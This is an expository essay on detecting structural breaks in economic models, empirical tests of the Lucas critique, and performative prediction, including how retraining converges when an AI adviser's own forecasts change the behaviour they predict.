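Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would if the tests were independent. Donald Andrews worked out the correct threshold in 1993. If the search covers the middle 70% of the sample, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.95. At a single date fixed in advance, chance alone would produce a ratio of 2.95 or more about three times in a thousand.

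The search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data because a regression on a handful of observations is unreliable. In a 40-year series, it therefore cannot find a break in the last six years. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, measured the effect of searching closer to the end, using 10,000 artificial series without a break, modelled on about 55 years of monthly US productivity data. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so about 6% of the time when it left out 15% at each end, and nearly 9% when it left out only 5%.

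That matters for Hansen (2001), who used the 5% margin in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* to look for a recent change in American labour productivity and found one in the mid-1990s. Van Norden's simulations put the probability of such a strong result without a break at 0.97% rather than 0.16%, so Hansen's conclusion still held.

For more recent dates, Andrews later proposed checking whether the model's latest errors are unusually large compared with its errors over earlier stretches of the same length. This test works within a few observations of the end of the sample, but it can mistake a noisier period for a change in the relationship.

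In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Casini and Perron (2018) review the methods that grew out of this work in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. For a given number of breaks, the analyst fits a separate regression to each segment and chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared error. There are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in 100 observations, but they involve at most 5,050 different segments, so a computer can calculate each segment's error once and use the results to find the best combination.

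Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the analyst also needs a rule for when to stop. In one procedure, the analyst tests for a single break, splits the data there if the test finds one, and repeats the process on each part until no part contains a significant break. The threshold rises with the number of parts, for the same reason that searching over dates raised it. The method suits abrupt changes better than gradual ones. Van Norden notes that Luca Benati found surprisingly little evidence of productivity breaks with it and thought the trend might be moving gradually instead.

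### Why detection takes time

Suppose that a long record has established the old average journey time precisely, and that the average then rises by δ minutes. If single journeys vary around the average with a standard deviation of σ minutes, the standard error of the new average after n mornings is σ/√n. The rise is typically 1.96 times its standard error, and so has about an even chance of passing the test, once

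n = (1.96 × σ / δ)²

With a rise of one minute, that takes about 35 mornings if the standard deviation is three minutes and about 138 if it is six. Doubling the standard deviation or halving the size of the break quadruples the wait. An analyst who has to search for the date of the break needs a ratio of 2.95, which more than doubles the wait.

Breaks in real economic data can take a long time to detect. Van Norden simulated changes in the trend of Canadian labour productivity, which grew by 1.4% a year in his sample. If growth doubled, Andrews's test for recent breaks had an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters. If growth rose by half, it took about five years to reach an even chance. He assumed that the analyst tested for a break at exactly the right date, so real delays would probably be longer.

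Economists now date the rise in US productivity growth to around 1995, but van Norden quotes Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen as recalling that even in 1998 normal statistical tests gave no real evidence of a change in the trend. Revisions to official figures add to the uncertainty. In Canadian data, strong evidence of a break in 1999 disappeared when the statistical office revised its GDP figures in May 2002.

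An AI adviser's users can therefore rely on a broken model for a long time before anyone can show that it is broken. The wait depends on how fast outcomes arrive. A route planner records thousands of trips a day, although trips on the same morning share the same jams and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent trips would. It may take decades to find out whether advice about pensions was right.

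### Shifts in the long-run mean

Some breaks hardly affect forecasts. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, define forecast failure as forecasts that are significantly less accurate than the model's past performance would suggest. A model that was always wrong does not fail in this sense if nothing changes, because its future errors will on average be about as large as its past ones.

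They argue that the main cause of forecast failure is a location shift, meaning a change in the average level around which a variable moves. Suppose journey times average 22 minutes, and half of any deviation carries over to the next day. The best forecast is then

forecast = 22 + 0.5 × (yesterday's time − 22)

If the carry-over falls from a half to a fifth, the forecasts get less precise, but journeys still vary around 22 minutes and the errors still average zero. If instead the carry-over stays at a half and the average rises to 25 minutes, the model predicts 23.5 minutes after a typical 25-minute journey, because it still puts the next journey halfway back to 22. Its forecasts will be 1.5 minutes too low on average until someone changes the model.

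Clements and Hendry illustrated this with a simulated system of two variables. They changed all its intercepts and feedback parameters by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors, but kept the long-run means the same. A plot of the result looked almost identical to a plot without the change. When they moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, the change was obvious.

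They also give a real example. In 1984, after a change in the law, British banks began to pay interest on ordinary current accounts, and people held more money in them. A model of M1, a measure of cash and current-account deposits, had worked for almost a decade, but it did not include the interest rate on those deposits. From 1985 to 1989 it repeatedly predicted that M1 would fall in real terms, when M1 was in fact rising at the fastest rate on record. Nearly all the outcomes fell outside the model's 95% forecast range.

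Forecasts of US inflation have also erred in one direction for years at a time. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) plots forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low from 1970 to 1980 and then too high for two decades.

A break that leaves the mean unchanged can still do damage when someone uses the model to choose a policy. Clements and Hendry (2010) warn that such breaks are hard to detect and need not noticeably affect forecasts, but can seriously distort policy if the response to a policy variable has changed, which was Lucas's concern.

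### How common breaks are

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, measured how widespread breaks were in the American economy. They took 76 monthly series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money, and paired each series with each of the others. For each of the 5,700 resulting pairs, they predicted one series from six months of its own past and six months of the other's.

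If no relationship had changed, tests that give a false alarm 10% of the time would on average reject stability in about 570 of the 5,700 pairs. Quandt's search rejected it in about 60% of the pairs, and another test, designed to detect drifting parameters, rejected it in more than 70%. The pairs overlap, so they are not separate pieces of evidence, but overlap alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Many of the estimated breaks fell in 1974–75 and 1980–81.

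Stock and Watson's tests that add up a model's errors, and so respond mainly to shifts in the mean, seldom rejected stability. This may not contradict Clements and Hendry, because Stock and Watson had converted most of the series into monthly changes. That turns a permanent jump in level into one unusual monthly change, so the tests could have missed many of the shifts that harm forecasts of levels.

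Instability also made it hard to know which predictor to trust. Stock gives the example of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. From 1971 to 1984, adding it to a forecast of US economic growth cut the average squared error to 0.48 times that of a forecast from past growth alone. From 1985 to 1999, adding it raised the error to 2.51 times that of the forecast from past growth alone. House prices, which had not helped in the earlier period, improved forecasts slightly in the later one.

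Stock and Watson compared 16 forecasting methods on the data after 1978. In 57% of pairs, the most accurate method was one that adapts slowly or not at all, either keeping its parameters fixed or re-estimating them every month on all the data so far. Two-variable models with drifting parameters, which can adapt faster, came first in only 10% of pairs. The forecasts were for one month ahead, which gives a slow model little time to go badly wrong, but they show that it is easier to detect instability than to forecast better by allowing for it.

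### Adjusting forecasts after a break

No method avoids the error on the day of an unforeseen break, so the aim is to stop repeating it. One widely used remedy is intercept correction, the kind of adjustment Lucas had seen forecasters make. In its simplest form, the forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the journey-time example, the forecasts are 1.5 minutes too low on average, and adding yesterday's error removes this bias. But it also adds the random part of yesterday's journey time to today's forecast. If the random part of each journey time has a variance of 1, the correction reduces the average squared error from 3.25 to 2. If the variance is 4, the correction raises the average squared error from 6.25 to 8.

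Which method forecasts best also depends on how far ahead one forecasts. Clements and Hendry cite a comparison at Norway's central bank between the bank's own model and a simple method that adapts quickly to shifts. Over a single stretch of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the simple method worst. When the researchers split the stretch into three and started new forecasts in each, the simple method did best.

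The correction also assumes that the latest error came from a lasting shift. In the second quarter of 2020, lockdowns caused output to collapse in many countries, but much of it returned in the third quarter. Carrying the second-quarter error forward would have made the next forecast far too low. *Forecasting Challenges* (Wenham, Hendry and colleagues, 2022) proposes ten principles for making forecasts more resilient, covering carbon emissions and pandemics as well as the economy.

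Another remedy is a rolling window, in which the forecaster estimates the model on only the most recent data. The best window length depends on the size of the break. Suppose the average journey time changed ten days ago and individual journey times have a standard deviation of three minutes. The table gives the expected squared error in the estimate of the new average.

| Days used | Average rose by 1 minute | Average rose by 3 minutes |
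|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Last 20 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
| Last 100 | 0.90 | 7.38 |
| Mean of the three estimates | 0.52 | 2.26 |

Ten days of data from after a break give an unbiased but noisy estimate. Adding ten days from before the break reduces the noise but introduces bias. This improves the estimate if the break was small, but makes it much worse if the break was large. A forecaster who knew the date and size of the break could choose the right window, but this information usually comes late because breaks take time to detect.

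Averaging forecasts from different windows protects against choosing a bad window. In the table, the average beats each individual window after the small break. After the large break, it avoids the worst errors but does worse than the ten-day window. According to Stock, averaging the forecasts of many models also works well in practice, while picking the model that has done best over the past two years tends to select models that were lucky.

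### Did the model's use cause the break?

None of these remedies requires knowing why the relationship changed, though a developer deciding whether to expand an AI adviser needs to know. Retraining on fresh data will correct for a closed lane, but if the adviser itself changed drivers' behaviour, the retrained model may change it again.

Economists can agree that a break happened and still dispute its cause. The standard deviation of annual US economic growth was 2.6% in the 1980s and 1.5% from 1990 to 2001, and several researchers dated the change to the mid-1980s. Economists credited better monetary policy, changes in the private economy or smaller shocks. Stock and Watson used four models to simulate the 1990s with the monetary policy of the 1970s. In these simulations, the change in policy explained at most 26% of the fall in volatility, and in one case it made volatility slightly worse.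 They had to rely on models because the data don't show what would have happened in the 1990s under the earlier policy.

Economists could identify the cause of the break in the British money example only because they knew about the new accounts. A break test on M1 alone would have shown a change in the mid-1980s, which someone might have taken for another case of Goodhart's law. Adding the missing interest rate would have shown that the old relationship needed an extra variable.

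Falling accuracy is no more reliable a guide. Rossi shows that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, more random variation in traffic makes forecasts worse even if the road's formula stays the same. She adds that a central bank that offsets every predictable movement in inflation will make inflation hard to predict, and that investors may destroy a pattern in asset prices by trading on it. In both cases people's use of forecasts reduces predictability, but the accuracy record alone doesn't show whether the cause is this or a change elsewhere in the economy.

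The adviser cannot have caused a break that clearly came before anyone used it. A break that came soon after is less conclusive, because a Chow test at the launch date may also pick up a lane closure two weeks earlier. Adoption is usually gradual, so its effect may look more like drift than a break. The evidence that the adviser was the cause would be stronger if the errors grew with the adoption share and shrank whenever the service went down for a few days.

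Differences in adoption between places help separate the adviser's effect from events that affect everyone. Suppose that, after a route planner launches in one city, its average error there rises from 2 to 5 minutes, while the same model's error in similar cities without the service rises from 2 to 4. The extra minute is an estimate of the advice's effect. It is right only if errors would otherwise have grown equally in all the cities, which may be false if people turn to route planners where traffic is already becoming less predictable.

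The advice must also not affect the comparison cities, which rules out a neighbouring town that receives diverted traffic. Comparing the app's users with non-users in the same city would miss a jam caused by the advice, because the jam delays both groups.

Choosing the cities at random ensures that traffic conditions don't determine which cities adopt the service. The developer can still compute forecasts for the cities without the service and keep them private, which allows a comparison between public and private predictions that isn't possible in ordinary use. If three of six cities are chosen at random to receive the advice and it has no effect, the chance that those three show the three largest increases in error is 1 in 20. A trial in which 10% of drivers follow the app may be a poor guide to what happens at 60%, so the developer would also have to vary the adoption share between cities.

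Such an experiment needs several separate systems. Cities have separate roads, but investors who trade the same shares all face the same price, and a country has only one central bank. An adviser used throughout such a system may leave no unaffected group for comparison, in which case researchers have to rely on timing, on changes in the share of people using the adviser, or on a model of how people respond.

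## Tests of the Lucas critique and the search for stable parameters

Few economists dispute the logic of the Lucas critique, but whether behaviour shifts enough to spoil policy advice is an empirical question, and for a long time the evidence was thin. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence in them that the critique mattered in practice. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Keynesian economists had taken a similar view from the start, arguing that the parameters of their models had stayed stable through the 1970s.

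### Super-exogeneity

Many of the studies that found evidence against the critique tested for super-exogeneity. A policy variable is super-exogenous for a relationship if the relationship's parameters stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes.

Suppose a government makes payments to households that vary from year to year, and half of any extra payment carries over to the next year. A household that receives an extra euro then expects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 euros in all. If it spends a tenth of the total it expects, it spends 20 cents at once. In symbols,

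spendingₜ = [B / (1 − φ)] × paymentₜ

paymentₜ = φ × paymentₜ₋₁ + vₜ

where B is 0.1, φ is 0.5 and v is random. If the government changes its rule so that φ is 0.8, an extra euro is a sign of 5 euros in all, and the household spends 50 cents. An econometrician who regresses spending on payments will find a coefficient of 0.2 before the change and 0.5 after it. If φ has changed and the coefficient is still 0.2, the household was not forecasting in the way Lucas assumed, and payments are super-exogenous for spending.

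The formal definition splits the joint distribution of the two variables into the distribution of payments, with parameters λ, and the distribution of spending given payments, with parameters θ. Super-exogeneity requires that θ contains everything the econometrician wants to know, that knowing λ does not help estimate θ while policy is constant, and that θ stays the same when λ changes. Lucas's θ(λ) violates the last condition because it makes θ depend on λ.

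The test looks for a break in the policy equation and none in the other equation. If neither breaks, the econometrician learns nothing, because policy may not have changed. If both break, the cause may be the policy change, as the Lucas critique predicts, or an unrelated event in the same year, so the test can produce evidence against the critique but cannot establish it. Finding no break in the other equation means little unless the test has enough power, which is the probability of detecting a real break.

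### Did old equations survive the Fed's change of policy?

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted monetary policy to bring inflation down. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) used this change to compare two kinds of model on quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend on their own past values and on past policy. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend on what people expect to happen next, because the model is derived from the choices of firms and households that plan ahead. If the critique was important in practice, the backward-looking model should have broken down when the Fed changed its behaviour.

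Both models used the same equation for the interest rate the Fed sets. Fitted to data up to the third quarter of 1979, this equation had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in that period and 1.85 points afterwards. Estrella and Fuhrer let the interest rate equation change at the break dates and tested whether the parameters of the inflation and output equations had stayed the same. The table gives the probability of finding a difference at least as large as theirs if those parameters had not changed.

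| Model | One break, in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, with shocks that persist | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

In the table, only the models designed to withstand a change of policy broke, but the evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. The break in the simple forward-looking model came entirely from a shift in the average levels of inflation and output, and correcting for the small sample raises its p-value from 0.0015 to 0.11. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break date instead of assuming one, they also found a break in the backward-looking model, in 1983, with a p-value of 0.019. They concluded that no model is strictly invariant to policy and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to advise on policy.

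Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how backward-looking equations could have looked stable if the Fed had changed its rule. By one estimate, the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in 1960–79, and by 1.53 points in 1987–97. Rudebusch simulated economies in which people have rational expectations, so that the critique holds by construction. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one, and people understood the new rule at once. He then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data and ran a Chow test at the date the rule changed.

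He used three pairs of rules and three degrees of forward-looking behaviour, with 5,000 samples for each combination. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time typically detected the break in only 6% of samples, and never in more than 16%.

Rudebusch argued that the breaks were hard to find because they were small. In his simulations, a one-point rise in the real interest rate reduced output by only about 0.09% in the next quarter, in line with US estimates. A new rule for setting interest rates therefore gave people little reason to behave differently. When he raised that figure to 0.2%, the test detected the break in up to 45% of samples.

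Some of the shifts Rudebusch called modest may still matter to a central bank. In one of his economies, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation ranged from 0.72 to 0.90, depending on the policy rule. If all that weight fell on the previous quarter, a rise in inflation would take about two quarters to fade by half at 0.72 and more than six at 0.90. He also left out changes in the equations' constant terms, though he acknowledged that a lower inflation target would shift them. Such a change would move average inflation, and Clements and Hendry found that shifts in averages do the most damage to forecasts.

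### Tests that miss real breaks

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, showed that the super-exogeneity test often fails to detect the critique even where it applies. He simulated an economy of forward-looking households and changed the central bank's money supply rule from one estimated for Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed for most of the 1970s, to one estimated for Paul Volcker. In 100-year samples where the test detected the rule change, it wrongly classed the equation for households' money demand as stable 40% of the time, and the equation for their spending 94% of the time. In 200-year samples, the figures were 9% and 83%. Rudebusch objected that models of this type match actual economic fluctuations poorly. That weakens Lindé's case that the critique has large effects, but passing a test that misses known breaks this often is still poor evidence that none occurred.

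Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another reason tests miss breaks. A policy change can alter the size of the random errors, which the Chow test assumes is constant. In their simulation, the central bank at first raises interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. A rise in expected inflation then lowers real interest rates, which stimulates demand and can produce the inflation people expected. Rudebusch had excluded such rules by raising the weakest responses to 1.1.

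When the simulated bank switches to a response of 1.5 points, the economy becomes less volatile, and the standard deviation of the unexplained part of inflation falls from 1.55 to 0.65. Lubik and Surico compared how often an ordinary Chow test detected the change with how often a version that allows for the lower standard deviation did.

| Equation | Ordinary test | Corrected test | Corrected test, about twice the data |
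|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% | 99% |

They then applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005. The ordinary test found no break in output or inflation, while the corrected one found breaks in all three equations. A further procedure dated the breaks to 1980 for the interest rate, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. One would expect this order if the Fed's new policy changed people's behaviour, but other events of the early 1980s could also have shifted the equations for inflation and output. Detection also depended on the size of the policy change. When the simulated bank raised its response from 1.5 to 2.5, even the corrected test detected the break in inflation only 23% of the time.

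### Models built on preferences and technology

Lucas's followers tried to avoid the problem by estimating structural parameters. The usual result is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which households and firms face random shocks and make plans over time that have to be consistent with one another. The economist holds their preferences and technology fixed and recalculates their decisions for each policy rule.

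In the example of government payments, households under the old rule spend 20 cents of each extra euro, and half of any extra payment carries over. If households forecast rationally, 0.2 = B / (1 − 0.5), so B is 0.1. For a new rule under which 80% carries over, the model predicts that they will spend 0.1 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 cents. The economist can make this prediction before any government has tried the rule.

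But suppose households never think ahead and spend 20 cents of any extra euro. They will still do so under the new rule, so the old regression will still be right. An economist who assumes rational expectations will calculate B as 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04, and a supposedly structural parameter will seem to have fallen by more than half. Estrella and Fuhrer write that a structural model can break either because it makes mistaken assumptions about expectations, as here, or because it misdescribes what people want or the constraints they face.

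Researchers have found this kind of drift in practice. In *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, Hurtado asked whether a DSGE model would have given policymakers in the 1970s better advice than their Phillips curves did, and found that most of the model's parameters drifted. Rudebusch cites tests that rejected the stability of an investment equation derived from firms' optimal choices and of a complete model of an optimising economy.

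Some parameters that economists treat as structural are really decisions. In the model that Lubik and Surico used, every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. But a firm that leaves its price alone for a year falls about 2% behind the general price level when inflation is 2%, and about 13% behind when inflation is 13%, so higher inflation gives it much more reason to change its price often. Preferences may also respond to policy. People who grow up with a generous state pension may never develop the habit of saving, and cutting the pension later would not give them the preferences of a generation that grew up without one.

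A parameter estimated for all households together can also change when no household changes its behaviour. Suppose poor households spend 90 cents of an extra euro and rich ones 10 cents. If the government divides its payments equally between the two groups, average spending is 50 cents per euro. If it gives 80% to the poor instead, the average rises to 74 cents, and a model with one representative household would need a new parameter. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) adds that the parameter estimates in such models assume that everyone's best plans can all be carried out together. If they cannot, the estimates no longer measure what they are meant to measure.

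Defenders of structural models can reply that drift shows economists what to fix. If firms reprice more often when inflation is high, economists can add a cost of changing prices to the model and let firms decide when to pay it. Defenders can also point out that a backward-looking equation that survived past changes of policy may still fail under a rule unlike any tried before. Rudebusch accepts this, as do Estrella and Fuhrer. To predict the effects of a new kind of rule, an economist needs some theory of how people will respond, so structural models are hard to do without, even though their predictions may be wrong.

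### Building counterfactuals from measured responses

In 2023 the economists Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a method that needs less theory. They showed that, in a broad class of models, the effects of a new policy rule can be calculated from the economy's responses to policy surprises under the existing one. The economist has to know how the economy responds both to an unexpected change in interest rates today and to news about rates in later periods.

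Suppose an oil shock raises inflation, the central bank responds by raising interest rates, and an economist wants to know what would have happened under a rule that kept rates unchanged. The table gives invented responses, in percentage points.

| Event | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the current rule | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1.5 |
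| Surprise rise in rates | +1 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| News of higher rates next year | 0 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Subtracting one surprise rise and half a unit of news from the oil shock leaves interest rates unchanged in both years. The same subtraction gives the inflation result for the alternative rule, 2.5 points in the first year and 2.35 in the second, without requiring the economist to estimate anyone's preferences.

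This works only if people care about the path of interest rates they expect and not about the rule that produces it. Lucas's model of producers in separate markets violates that condition, because the producers' response to a price depends on how erratic policy has usually been. Responses must also be proportional, so that a surprise half as large has half the effect, which is less plausible for very large changes.

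An exact answer from this method can also require responses to news about every future period, but economists have good estimates for only a few kinds of surprise. With only the surprise rise in the table, the economist could cancel the first year's increase in rates but would leave half a point in the second year. In 2024 McKay, Wolf and Tomás Caravello proposed filling such gaps with structural models that match the responses economists have measured. The results then depend on theory again, but only for the missing responses.

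### When the policymaker takes the advice

Lucas recommended comparing permanent policy rules that people understand. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) describes an inconsistency in this advice that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon pointed out in the early 1980s. People in the model expect the current rule to last for ever, and when the government replaces it, they expect the new one to last for ever too. People who forecast rationally would know that governments change their rules, sometimes because an economist advises it. The critique therefore applies to the method Lucas recommended, since a policymaker who takes advice is part of what people are trying to forecast.

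The investment tax credit shows how this can distort an estimate. In the earlier example, a permanent credit cut the yearly cost of a machine from 29 euros to 26.1. Suppose an economist recommends that credit, and firms see an even chance that the government will introduce it next year. If it does, a machine bought now will lose an extra 8.5 euros in resale value. The expected yearly cost therefore rises to 33.25 euros, and some firms delay buying before the government has acted. When the credit arrives, the cost falls by 7.15 euros, about two and a half times the 2.9 euros we would get by comparing permanent rules.

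Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon proposed treating the policy rule itself as random, so that people assign a probability to each possible rule and never regard any as permanent. Taken to its limit, a complete model would already include the probability that the government takes an adviser's advice, which makes the adviser's role odd. Lubik and Surico raise a related doubt about DSGE models, which often describe households and firms as optimising but simply assume a rule for the central bank.

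### How large a change has to be

Leeper and Zha modelled random changes in the policy rule to work out when an adviser can safely ignore the critique. In their model, the money supply grows by about 3% a year on average in one regime and about 13% in the other. People cannot see which regime is in force, so they infer it from the money growth they observe. A policy move has a direct effect, which Leeper and Zha calculate by holding beliefs about the regime fixed. It has a further effect if it changes those beliefs.

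People start out 98% sure that they are in the low-growth regime. The central bank then makes money grow faster than they expect. The table shows how the resulting change in beliefs affects output after four years. Surprises are measured in standard deviations of a normal monthly surprise, and effects in standard deviations of the usual direct effect.

| Policy move | Effect on output through beliefs |
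|---|---|
| Surprise of 2/3 every month for 48 months | −3.50 |
| Surprise of 1/3 every month for 48 months | −0.63 |
| Surprise of 8 every month for 4 months, then none | −0.17 |
| 2/3 for 48 months, but high growth normally lasts one year instead of ten | −1.20 |
| 2/3 for 48 months, with regimes estimated from US data (6.4% and 9.4% growth) | −0.06 |

Four months of huge surprises add up to the same total as 48 months of small ones, but after four years the huge ones have little effect through beliefs. People quickly conclude that the regime has changed, then change their minds when the surprises stop. The small surprises continue for all 48 months, and by the end people put the chance that they are still in the low-growth regime at only 4%.

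An adviser cannot observe these beliefs directly, so Leeper and Zha suggest checking whether the direct effects of a proposed move would be unusual under the current regime:

Z = (C₀ε₄₈ + C₁ε₄₇ + … + C₄₇ε₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C₄₇²)

Here εⱼ is the surprise in month j, and Cₛ is the effect of a surprise of one standard deviation s months later. They call a move modest if Z is well between −2 and 2. If every surprise had the same lasting effect, surprises of 2/3 in each of 48 months would give a Z of about 4.6, although no single month would look odd. A high Z is only a warning, since with the regimes estimated from US data, the same policy has a Z of 4.54 for prices but hardly changes anyone's beliefs.

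Leeper and Zha applied the check to decisions the Fed faced in 1990, when its main interest rate was 8.2%. Holding the rate there for four years scored −7.09 for output, so an adviser should not trust a forecast of that policy based on past data. Raising the rate to nearly 9% for four months scored only −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. Yet this modest move raised the estimated probability that the economy would shrink in 1991 to 53%, from 27% under the path the Fed actually chose. Harrison (2014) argues that economists should run the same check on structural models when they simulate announcements about future interest rates, because people in those models usually never doubt which regime is in force.

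The Lucas critique therefore matters most when a new rule differs greatly from the old one, lasts, and is noticed by people who have something to gain by responding. The Fed's 1979 policy change was large, lasting and widely noticed, but in Rudebusch's simulations similar changes had little effect on spending because spending depended only weakly on interest rates. Firms in the tax credit example had much more to gain by changing the timing of their machine purchases.

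## Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced

Lucas wanted economists to work out how people would respond to a policy before any government tried it. Developers of machine-learning models usually simply deploy a model, collect new data and refit the model, much as the government did in Kydland and Prescott's simulations. This can work only if some model remains accurate once people act on it, and if repeated refitting leads to that model.

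### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Morgenstern thought that publishing an economic forecast would necessarily invalidate it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections, showed that a forecaster can in principle avoid this by publishing a forecast that already allows for the public's reaction to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the argument. Suppose the outcome always lies between 0 and 100 and changes without sudden jumps as the published forecast changes. The outcome must be at or above a forecast of 0 and at or below a forecast of 100. Because there are no jumps, the outcome must equal the forecast at some value from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

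Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast, but supporters stay at home when victory looks certain. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this by pulling the chance of winning towards 50% when the published forecast is extreme:

chance after publication = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.9, where w = 4 × (forecast − 0.5)²

If the forecaster publishes 90%, w is 0.64 and the candidate's chance drops to about 64%, but if the forecaster publishes 77.7%, the chance drops to 77.7%, matching the forecast.

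To find that number, the forecaster had to know the formula for the voters' reaction. The 1954 argument proves that a correct public forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it when the reaction is unknown.

It also fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. If an event happens whenever the forecast puts its probability below a half, and never otherwise, every definite forecast is wrong. A route planner could face something close to this if all its users take whichever road it recommends.

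There may also be several correct forecasts. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI's forecast is p, the probability of a run is

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% becomes correct once the newspaper prints it. The depositors would much prefer 10%, but accuracy is no reason to choose it over the others.

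### Setting each forecast to the last outcome

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react might simply assume that the next outcome will be like the last one. Suppose the percentage change in a crop's price depends on the published forecast as follows:

outcome = 10 + b × forecast

If a high forecast leads farmers to plant more, which lowers the price, b is negative. If it leads traders to hoard the crop, which raises the price, b is positive. In the table, the first forecast is 10 and each later forecast equals the previous outcome.

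| | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Second outcome | 17.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Third outcome | 18.75 | 6.25 | −16.25 |
| Fourth outcome | 19.38 | 6.88 | 34.38 |
| Correct public forecast | 20 | 6.67 | 4 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by b. If b is −0.5, the distance halves each round, and the forecasts overshoot by less and less. If b is −1.5, the distance grows by half each round, so a forecaster who keeps copying the last outcome moves further from the correct forecast, even though a forecast of 4 would have been right from the start.

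Smaller adjustments can help. If b is −1.5 and the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way from the old forecast to the latest outcome, the forecasts go from 10 to 7, 5.5 and 4.75, and approach 4. This works because the forecaster was overreacting. If b is 1.5, people's reactions push the outcome even further than the forecast from the correct value of −20, so the forecasts keep moving away from it, and smaller steps only slow them down.

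A forecaster could also use the first two rounds to estimate b. A forecast of 10 led to −5 and a forecast of −5 led to 17.5, so each extra point of forecast lowers the outcome by 1.5 points. The forecaster can then publish 10 / (1 + 1.5) = 4. This is close to what Lucas asked of economists, since it means estimating how people respond to the forecasting rule. With noisy data, estimating b would take more than two rounds.

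When there are several correct forecasts, the starting point affects which one a forecaster reaches. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 55% and keeps updating to the latest probability of a run will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% will drift up to 90%. Either newspaper could end up with an excellent record.

### When retraining converges

The paper that founded the field of performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), *Performative Prediction*, extends this reasoning from single numbers to machine-learning models. Performative prediction is prediction in which the deployed model changes the distribution of the data it is judged on. A model has a list of parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people live with that model. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model fits each observation z. Retraining means finding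 the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A model is a stable point if retraining it on the data produced after its deployment returns the same parameters. The model is still the best fit to that data, so the developer has no reason to change it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

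ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution changes by at most ε, measured as the average distance the observations would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. It must be positive, because if the loss were flat around its minimum, a small shift in the data could move the best-fitting parameters a long way.

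Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. For the crop forecasts, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the absolute value of b. The condition then requires b to lie between −1 and 1, which matches the table.

Outside these conditions, retraining can fail even when people barely react. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear rather than bowl-shaped, so the best parameter is always at one end of the permitted range, −1 or 1. The data shift slightly towards whichever end the current model is at, which makes the opposite end fit best. Retraining then switches between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

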